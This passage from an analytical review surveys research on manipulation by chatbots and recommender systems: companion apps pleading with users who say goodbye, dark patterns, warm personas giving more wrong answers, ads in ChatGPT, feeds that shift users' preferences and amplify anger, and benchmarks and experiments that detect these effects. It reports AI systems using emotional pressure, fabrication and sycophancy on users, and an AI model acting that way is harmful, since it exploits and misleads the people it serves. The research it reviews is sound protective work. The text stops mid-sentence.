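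They also suggest that DeepSeek's higher rate of fabrication in the ordinary test shows that it tends to manipulate spontaneously. This seems wrong, because the ordinary test already pressured models to manipulate. Its prompt gave each model a "hidden KPI" (a performance target), listed the user's vulnerabilities, and asked the model to plan how to reach the target without mentioning it. A model that obeyed would appear to be hiding its aims, which counts as a manipulation strategy.

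Other instructions also push the scores up. The judge had to count even one extra empathetic sentence as manipulation if the reasoning showed a purpose behind it. The simulated user had to waver 30% to 60% of the time when a reply targeted a weakness. Human annotators agreed only moderately with the judge (correlation 0.46).

The absolute scores are therefore a poor measure of how often these models manipulate people in ordinary use. Comparing the instructions is more informative because the scenarios and the judge stayed the same. A few sentences that the user never sees made DeepSeek-V3.2 use more or less emotional pressure, but had much less effect on GPT-5.4. How much an operator's instructions matter therefore depends on the model.

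### What companion apps say when people leave

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. People often say goodbye to these chatbots instead of just closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three datasets included a farewell. Among long conversations, the share could exceed half. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app still has time to respond.

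The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o simulated the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then judged whether the chatbot's reply was emotionally manipulative. They classified 59% of replies from PolyBuzz as manipulative, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

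About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In 13%, the chatbot wrote as if it could physically stop the user or as if the user needed its permission to leave.

The audit shows what the apps wrote, but it can't separate the possible causes. The evidence on business models is mixed. Flourish, a public benefit corporation, was the only app without premium add-ons, and it never pleaded with users. But Chai carried ads and produced manipulative replies less than half as often as Replika, which apparently carried none. Users may also have written some of the clingy personalities, since Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters. One reply described grabbing the user's arm and put the action between asterisks, which looks like imitation of online role-play, where this is a convention.

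De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person randomly received either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of these replies from an app and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using it and to criticise it to others.

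| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Would quit the app | Would criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Promise of "one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

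All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary farewell did. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement must refer to the number of messages, because the time people stayed rose at most about sixfold.

The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious, while other replies made them angry enough to write back and object. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43%, the person answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot as they left. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

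The needy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to quit or criticise the imagined app. The promise of "one more thing" did not significantly increase either inclination, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the ordinary farewell. This comparison may slightly understate the promise's effect, because the ordinary farewell was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which could itself have annoyed people.

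This promise would probably win an A/B test too, because it kept people longest, and a company that also tracked complaints might see no reason to drop it. The study doesn't show that any company ran such a test. It measured a minute or two of extra chat among paid participants who were new to the companion, and what people said they would do about an imaginary app. Someone who has talked to the same companion for years might react quite differently to being told that it needs them.

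### Dark patterns beyond the goodbye

Joshi and colleagues looked for pressure in the rest of the product. They reviewed published lists of dark patterns from websites, games and social media, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and searched for examples. They ended up with 37 patterns in five groups.

| Group | An example they give |
|---|---|
| Data and memory | Meta AI promised to keep a user's secret, though staff may be able to read chats |
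| Misleading information | Replika advertised "a companion that truly cares" |
| Engagement | ChatGPT ended a reply by teasing something it would reveal if the user continued |
| False emotional connection | Kindroid created social media accounts on which paying users could post as their companions |
| Pressure to pay | Replika sent a blurred "romantic selfie" that the user couldn't view, then mentioned its paid version |

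Even a safeguard can contain a dark pattern. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the pop-up puts "Keep chatting" on a large black button. The option to end the conversation is a small line of text labeled "This was helpful", which doesn't make its function obvious.

In a far more serious case, a Meta chatbot reportedly assured a 76-year-old man that it was a real woman and gave him the address of "her" apartment, and the case reportedly ended in tragedy. The man was deceived about what he was talking to, but the report argues that dark patterns can also work on people who know they are using a chatbot. For example, someone may find it hard to be rude to a companion even though they understand that it has no feelings.

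The list is useful for deciding what to look for, but it doesn't show how often each pattern occurs. Some of the examples are also debatable. When a user wanted advice on furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions. The report counts this as a dark pattern, though any interior designer would ask the same. It also classifies ChatGPT's offer to interpret a user's lab results as exploiting a moment of stress, even though ChatGPT advised leaving out names and ID numbers. Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can be helpful, and worry mainly about persistent requests from a company that profits from the data.

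They recommend that developers make role-play and simulated emotion opt-in, build in natural breaks, and avoid using emotional attachment to sell things. Companions would still be available to people who want them, but someone who came for help with a recipe wouldn't get one by default.

### Warm personas make more mistakes

A chatbot with a warm personality can mislead people even if no one is trying to keep them talking. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies. No one rated the models' answers, as raters do in RLHF, so the models couldn't learn to win a rater's approval.

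The researchers then asked the models questions about facts, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points.

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models also depended on what users said about their feelings and beliefs. When a user expressed sadness along with the question, the gap grew to 11.9 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in every eight answers. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user combined a false belief with an emotion. People who turn to a companion chatbot for comfort are likely to express both.

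Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' extra mistakes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. Warm replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference in errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, the effect on error rates ranged from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13. Fine-tuning in general is therefore unlikely to explain the extra mistakes.

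A system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, so an operator could make a chatbot less reliable without retraining it.

A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In a summary of it, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate" and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. The 30% figure is a maximum, and the averages in the 2025 paper are much smaller.

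These results need not conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a warm tone made no significant difference to how a sycophantic reply affected people. They changed the tone while keeping the reply's judgement of the user the same, whereas in the warmth study, training a model to change its tone also changed its judgement. A developer who thinks of personality as only a matter of style could easily miss this, particularly if the model still does well on standard tests.

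The mistakes are not necessarily manipulation, since the experiment gave the models no goal to advance. They are more worrying in a product whose company also has a reason to keep users attached, because the people a warm chatbot is most likely to mislead may be the ones who trust it most.

### What memory adds

A chatbot with a record of past conversations could in principle learn which appeals work on a particular person and use them again. Joshi and colleagues call this emotional manipulation through hyper-personalisation. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated ratings, and it learned to do something similar with short user profiles.

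Companies hold enough data. Joshi and colleagues note that ChatGPT saves chats by default unless the user deletes them or chooses a temporary chat. Meta AI draws on data from a person's other Meta profiles, including data from before Meta AI existed, and doesn't let users opt out of having their chats train its models. Companies tell users that this improves the service, but users can't see which data a helpful reply needs.

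Evidence that companies use memory to pressure users is much weaker. Joshi and colleagues report no evidence that chatbot companies deliberately target people at vulnerable moments. CogManip gave its models a list of the user's weaknesses, as a memory might, but didn't test them without it, so it can't show how much the list helped. The companion apps sent pleading messages without any history with the user, since De Freitas and colleagues used a new account or started a new conversation each time.

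Memory can also make a chatbot harder to leave. Joshi and colleagues describe a researcher who lost two years of work after turning off a data setting in ChatGPT. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a user described it as "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". A company could exploit such attachment by threatening to erase a companion's memories unless the user paid. The report discusses this possibility but says no one has yet observed it in a chatbot.

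### Adverts and sales goals

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. The ads started on 9 February for US adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT ads and OpenAI was extending them to 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

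OpenAI's stated reason is that these plans need expensive infrastructure, and that ads let more people use ChatGPT without paying or running into strict limits. It also argues that ads can help people find products they would otherwise have missed. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026) lists the company's safeguards:

- OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and says that they don't influence those answers.
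- Advertisers get totals such as views and clicks, but not users' conversations or memories.
- Minors see no ads, and none appear on sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics.
- Users can dismiss an ad, ask why they got it and turn off personalisation.

By default, though, OpenAI chooses the ads using the current topic, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports that free users can also turn ads off, but then get fewer messages a day. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic responded by promising to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads.

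In these sources, the only support for the promise that ads don't affect answers is OpenAI's word. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees the ads. To test the promise itself, researchers would instead need to put the same questions to user accounts with and without ads and check whether the answers favoured advertisers.

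Even if the promise holds and an advertiser's payment can't change a recommendation, advertising could still lead to pressure on users, because a reply that keeps them talking creates more opportunities to show ads. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a prompt. Each extra prompt could therefore bring another ad. That this gives OpenAI a reason to prolong conversations is an inference from its business model. It would become an incentive in training only if OpenAI used advertising revenue, or a closely related measure such as time spent, to train its models or choose between them.

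Recommendations can be hard to judge even without a sponsor. Joshi and colleagues point out that ChatGPT was already suggesting products before it had ads, and that users couldn't tell whether a suggestion came from their own history, search results or a commercial arrangement. They also cite work by Liang and colleagues suggesting that RLHF can lead a model to recommend a product despite having negative information about it.

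The line between answer and advert may become less clear if users can talk to the adverts. OpenAI plans ads that people can ask questions before deciding whether to buy, according to The Decoder. Users would know that an advertiser was involved, but might not see what it had told the chatbot to achieve. CogManip's shopping conversations roughly test this situation. In them, the models relied more on invented facts and false authority than they did when giving emotional support. However, GPT-4o played the customer, so the experiment can't show how many people would have bought the product.

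## How manipulation by recommenders is detected

The recommender that learned to polarise its users did so in a simulation, where its builders could look up every user's preferences. Nobody can do that on a real platform, and what investigators can find out depends mostly on their access. A platform's own staff have years of logs and can train new versions of the feed. Outside researchers can recruit users to help them, and anyone can open an account and watch what comes up. In their 2023 paper on defining manipulation, Carroll and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to monitor a recommender's effects without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the results might damage their reputation.

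### Forecasting preference shifts from a platform's logs

Ideally, a platform would find out how a new recommender will change people before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this using platforms' existing records of the lists of items each user saw and the item she chose from each list.

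These logs don't contain preferences, so the researchers have to infer them. They represent the user's preferences, u, and an item, x, as lists of numbers. The item's value to the user is u·x, the sum of the products of matching numbers, which is large when the two lists point in the same direction. They then assume a rule for how people choose:

P(user chooses x) ∝ (share of x in the list) × e^(β u·x)

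A larger β means that the user more reliably picks what she values most. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Train a neural network on the logs. It estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and the choice rule turns that estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people really chose.
2. Let the new recommender, which no real user has encountered, produce a list for someone with that history, and draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction.
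3. Add the simulated list and choice to the history, estimate the preferences again, and repeat.
4. Do this many times for many users and average the results.

The result is a forecast of what people will want after using the new recommender for a while. Someone still has to decide whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues list "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be especially problematic, and measure how far the forecast departs from them, rather than trying to define bad changes. One is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they call the natural preference shift.

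To measure the departure, they take the items the user chose under the new recommender and ask what those items would have been worth to her if her preferences had followed the safe shift instead:

distance = total value under her actual preferences − total value under the safe-shift preferences

In an invented example, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and her preference. She starts at 130°, and a feed moves her to 80° and serves items at 80°. Each item is now worth 1 to her but would have been worth 0.64 to her earlier self, a distance of 0.36 per item. If the feed had moved her to 270° and served items there, each item would still be worth 1 to her and engagement would be the same, but each would have been worth −0.77 to her earlier self, a distance of 1.77.

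A designer can also subtract this distance from the reward during training. Let r be an item's value to the user now, r₀ its value under her initial preferences and rₙ its value under the natural ones. Subtracting a third of each distance gives:

r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − rₙ) = ⅓(r + r₀ + rₙ)

Penalising the shift therefore means rewarding the recommender partly for items the user would have valued anyway. Carroll and colleagues tested this equally weighted version.

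### What the penalty did in simulation

The experiment used simulated users because there would have been no way to check the preferences inferred for real people. The users' preferences started near 130° on a circle, and the users gradually adopted preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. They chose more predictably in two other regions of the circle, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The table gives average totals for four recommenders that were trained and scored with full access to the simulated users.

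| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when measured by their original preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but not as far.

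The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a platform that depends on advertising might disagree, especially since the penalised system also got less engagement than the plain myopic one. The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised system was trained on that same sum, so the rise shows that the training worked and isn't independent evidence that users would be better off. The sum weights engagement and each baseline equally, but on these figures the penalised recommender would still score higher as long as each baseline counted for more than about a fifth as much as engagement.

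A real platform would have to rely on the network's estimates for both training and scoring. When the researchers trained recommenders this way, the penalised one had a true score of 15.52 and an estimated score of 15.15, while the unpenalised one had a true score of 3.36 and an estimated score of 7.17. The network ranked the two correctly but gave the harmful, unpenalised recommender more than twice its true score, so a platform that approved any recommender with an estimated score above 6, for example, would have released it.

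The forecast also depends on the choice rule. When the researchers used a wrong rule, the preference estimates stayed fairly accurate, but the predictions of choices got worse, which a platform could notice and use to find a better rule. Real people are harder to model than these users because their tastes also change with their beliefs about the world. Carroll and colleagues expect that modeling this might take much more data, and more varied data. They also deliberately chose a setting in which manipulating preferences benefited the recommender, so the experiment can't show how often it does so in practice. To check only whether a training method reveals an incentive to manipulate preferences, a developer could use the unit tests described earlier, which need no model of real users.

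### No feed is neutral

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with a version of herself who could look through all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed. No such person exists, so they settle for the random feed, which at least prevents the recommender from steering her.

A random feed still changes people. In the simulation, it made users drift in the opposite direction from both unpenalised recommenders. On a real platform, a random feed would also draw on whatever people had uploaded, and creators make what the existing algorithm rewards, so the baseline would partly reflect the algorithm being tested. Using users' initial preferences as the baseline avoids this problem but flags every change, welcome or not. The random baseline could also flag the listener who came to love opera, since a random feed might never have played her enough of it.

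Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete and that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. The distance is therefore a reasonable way to choose which systems to examine more closely, but a poor way to decide whether a system has manipulated anyone.

### Comparing two feeds for the same person

Researchers without a platform's logs can ask its users for help, but they must then work out whether a feed shows angry posts because of the recommender or because the user chose to follow angry people. Studies of YouTube, for example, found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that its recommendations led them there.

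Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recount this history in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* and designed their audit of Twitter to deal with it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed, and participants rated all the tweets in random order. Because both sets were collected for the same person at the same time, that person's choice of whom to follow couldn't by itself explain the difference between them.

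The ranking amplified anger most. The people who wrote the tweets it picked seemed angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average algorithmic tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones, or 77% for politics. The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents by 0.17. Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including both anger and happiness. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that happy users come back.

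For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, they wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform. People spent longer with a feed whose political content they wanted less, much as Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict.

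The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one by one is very different from scrolling. The audit also recorded only immediate reactions, so it can't show whether a reader who felt worse about the other party after a tweet still did the next morning. And the chronological feed isn't entirely free of the algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them.

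### Reordering X while people use it

A field experiment can test whether a change in ranking changes people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran one on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without the company's help, and reported it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025). A preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

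The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed an extension that intercepted their feed each time they opened X in a browser. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. For the first three days the extension left feeds unchanged, and flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. It then changed the treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment (727 people) it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other (529 people) it added flagged posts that suited the participant's own side. Northeastern University quoted co-author Chenyan Jia as saying that the team removed nothing from anyone's feed.

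Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer afterwards, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate these changes with about three years of change in American attitudes. The effects are small, and their confidence intervals only just exclude zero (the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06). The evidence is stronger because two separate experiments moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions. Short surveys inside the feed also found changes of about 5 points in anger, which had gone by the day after the experiment ended.

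Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in reposts, likes or time spent, and flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. They welcome this because it suggests a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. But it also weakens the idea that a recommender trained on engagement would learn to show more of them. Political posts as a whole did get more engagement than other posts, so an engagement-based feed might still amplify the hostile ones along with the rest. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. People who saw extra hostile posts had a repost rate of 1.07%, against 0.52% in their control group, and even this difference was not significant.

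The researchers, not X, decided how to reorder these feeds, so the experiment shows that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's own ranking does. The first finding is still a necessary part of the case against real feeds. The experiment also lasted only one week and included only people who used X in a browser and already saw a fair amount of politics.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

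In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking X was already using. In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one or the other for about seven weeks that summer, paid them to stick with it, and reported results for the 4,965 who finished.

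About a quarter of these people had been using the chronological feed. Switching them to the algorithm raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm had no measurable effect on which party people identified with, hostility between the parties or life satisfaction.

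The experiment switched the algorithm off for everyone else, and their political views didn't change. This part of the study had more than three times as many participants as the other, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the result. A large earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had also found no political effect from switching to a chronological feed, and many people had concluded that feed algorithms don't matter much for opinions.

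Gauthier and colleagues offer a different explanation. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and people who switched away from it kept following the same accounts. If the algorithm works partly by changing whom people follow, much of its influence will remain after it is turned off. An auditor who turns a feed off and sees no change may therefore wrongly declare it harmless, because it could have changed whom users follow years earlier.

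The main difficulty is that the two groups had chosen their original feeds. Those who preferred the chronological one were a little older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers admit that it could still reflect something they hadn't measured, such as a stronger desire for control. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all the shift.

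### Donated feeds and test accounts

Some participants in the X study also took part in data donation, in which users give researchers a copy of what a platform showed them or recorded about them. An extension saved the first 100 posts a participant would see under each setting to a file on her computer, and she could choose whether to upload it. In the donated feeds, posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, while conservative posts made up 14.6% and 17.1%, respectively. These feeds came from real users and reflect years of their behaviour. But only 599 people, about one in eight, donated one at the end of the study, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Donors may also differ from people who would rather not share what they look at.

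Auditors can test a recommender without recruiting users by creating test accounts, or "sock puppets", which software operates according to a script. The auditor gives each account a profile, has it watch or follow certain things, and records what the platform recommends. The auditor can make two accounts identical except in one respect, so that a lasting difference in their recommendations must come from that respect or from chance.

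Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 such experiments in three US states for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026). They seeded each account with either Democratic or Republican videos and recorded what the "For You" feed served. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the accounts ran from 30 April to 11 November 2024 and were assigned ages between 22 and 24. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that TikTok users have only indirect control over which video comes next. This makes TikTok well suited to the method.

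Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told PsyPost after the earlier version appeared that TikTok had consistently promoted more Republican-leaning content in all three states. Both kinds of account got more videos attacking the other party than praising their own, and the pattern was stronger for Republican accounts. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* notes that the same team had previously found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's recommendations in the United States. The method therefore doesn't find the same political skew on every platform.

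Rahwan said that videos' popularity and engagement couldn't explain the skew. Outsiders can check this only against the numbers TikTok displays, such as likes. They can't see how long TikTok predicted each viewer would keep watching. If young Republicans watched partisan videos for longer, a feed that predicted viewing time well would show them more of those videos. A skewed feed therefore doesn't prove that anyone skewed it on purpose.

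Test accounts also have no opinions to change. A script can show what a platform would recommend to a 22-year-old who watches certain political videos, but not whether she would believe them. Real people also behave less consistently than scripts. Most have several interests, get bored and skip things, and the feed responds to all of it.

### Asking people what they wish they wanted

Researchers can use surveys to compare a feed with what its users would choose on reflection. Milli and colleagues cite one by Rathje and others, in which US adults said that social media platforms amplify negative and hostile content but shouldn't. People can easily give the respectable answer to general questions like this. Milli and colleagues instead asked people about particular tweets from their own feeds, which makes it harder for them to condemn outrage in general while enjoying specific examples of it.

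The researchers also used the answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Giving people what they want on reflection may therefore do more for their mood than for political debate. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a great deal and the feed favoured the reader's own side no more than Twitter's did. Both versions chose from only about twenty tweets per person, so neither shows what a platform could do with its full supply.

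Surveys can miss manipulation because someone whose wants have already been changed by a feed may sincerely endorse it. The user whom the feed moved from 130° to 80° would give every item at 80° the highest rating. A survey would have to record her wishes before she started using the feed, and someone would then have to decide whether her earlier or later wishes count. The same difficulty arises with Carroll and colleagues' two baselines.

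### What companies already know

Platforms can answer many of these questions better than anyone else, because they run randomised experiments on their users all the time. Companies publish some of the results, and others come out against their wishes. Twitter's researchers published the internal tests in which people used Twitter for longer with the engagement-based feed. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked a large collection of internal documents, including research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. Later that year the press obtained a TikTok document. According to the resulting report, cited by Milli and colleagues, TikTok's algorithm predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Lawsuits and regulators can force companies to hand over more, and the European Commission's case against TikTok drew on internal documents.

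Internal documents can reveal what a system optimises and what its owners knew, which test accounts cannot establish. But the people who leak or request documents pick the ones that support their case, and a company defending itself does the same. An internal slide may also report a small survey that nobody checked. Documents describe the system at the time they were written, and that version may be several versions old.

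### Which parts of manipulation each method can show

The four axes from the first section give a way of comparing the methods.

| Method | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference forecasts from logs | Yes, if the user model is accurate | Perhaps, with further training runs | No | Only against a chosen baseline |
| Comparing feeds | Weak hints | No | No | Conflict with users' stated wishes |
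| Field experiments | No | No | Partly, by asking what people noticed | Changes in attitudes, mood or well-being |
| Test accounts and donated feeds | Weak hints | No | No | Exposure only |
| Surveys of considered wishes | No | No | Partly | By users' own judgement |
| Internal documents | Yes, if they state the objective | Of the staff, not the system | What the company disclosed | Whatever the company measured |

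The field experiments are the best evidence that ranking influences people, and they suggest that the influence can be hard to notice. In the *Science* experiment, 74% of participants reported that the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. Whether the influence was harmful is partly a political question. More hostility towards fellow citizens is a plausible harm, but a move towards conservative opinions is no more harmful in itself than a move towards liberal ones.

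None of these studies shows that a feed had learned to change its users in order to earn more reward later. X's algorithm could have shifted opinions simply because conservative activists' posts attracted many likes and replies. If X was still using something like the myopic formula that Twitter had published a few months before the *Nature* experiment, the shift seems more likely to have been a side effect. However, A/B tests could have favoured whichever version changed people most profitably.

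An outsider could look for the sequence that Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned, showing unwelcome articles first and appealing ones later. But a harmless feed that tried out new topics and then settled on the popular ones would look much the same from outside.

A developer could do better by applying Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploiting user tampering to a user model of the kind Carroll and colleagues trained. The developer would train the recommender once with the full user model and once with each user's preferences following a fixed course, then compare what the two versions recommend. Any large difference would still need checking, because the user model might treat people's ordinary changes of mind as effects of the feed. If the two versions behaved alike, removing the incentive to change users would probably achieve little, and the developer would do better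 to change the weights in the ranking formula.

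## How manipulation by chatbots is detected

An investigator can count the appeals to guilt or false deadlines in a chatbot's transcript, but it is harder to find out how they affected the user. The cheapest tests involve no human users, while the most expensive recruit thousands of people or analyse conversations that only the company holds.

### Prompts scored by a model judge

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that researchers give to many models to compare them. A simple sycophancy benchmark asks a factual question twice, once on its own and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and counts how often the opinion changes the answer. Software can score this automatically because the question has a right answer. Detecting false friendship requires reading each reply, because there is no right answer to compare it with. Researchers often give this job to another language model,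 known as a judge.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested language models for six kinds of dark pattern. They described each kind, wrote prompts intended to provoke it, and had language models produce more in the same style, for a total of 660. Fourteen models each replied once to every prompt. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then read all 9,240 replies and judged whether each showed the pattern its prompt was meant to provoke.

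| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Writing misinformation, advice on crime or other harmful text | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
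| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's beliefs with even slight dishonesty | 13% |

The average rate across categories was 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 30%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61%. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

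They don't show how often the models did these things in ordinary use, either, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke this behavior. Different prompts can give very different results. For example, sycophancy was the rarest pattern here but was common when Cheng and colleagues tested models on Reddit posts.

Some of the categories also may not measure manipulation. A model that writes misinformation at a user's request is following that user's instructions, even if the text could harm others. (Leaving this category out would lower the average only to 47%.) GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of cases and Mistral 7B in 1%, and Kran and colleagues conclude from the brand bias results that companies explicitly designed some models to favour their own products. But a model could also pick up this preference from training text that mentions ChatGPT far more often than its rivals.

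The judges have biases too. The Gemini judge rated Gemini models more leniently on brand bias than the other two judges did. Using several judges helps reveal such favouritism, but not a mistake that all three share. Kran and colleagues also had human experts in dark patterns review the samples.

A benchmark like this costs little enough to run on every new version of a model, and it can reveal unintended changes. But it usually tests the model without the company's private system prompt, which can strongly affect how much pressure a chatbot applies. Its main weakness is that a judge can recognise an attempt at manipulation, such as a plea to stay, but can't tell whether it would work.

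### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people for nine experiments on the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. They ran one experiment for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India).

Each participant rated a belief from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated the belief again. About a third read information cards. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had secret instructions to move them towards one side. The "explicit steering" instructions required particular manipulative techniques. The "non-explicit steering" instructions set the same kind of goal but prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. The cards were also one-sided, so the study compared two biased sources.

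Participants then made decisions that seemed to have real consequences:

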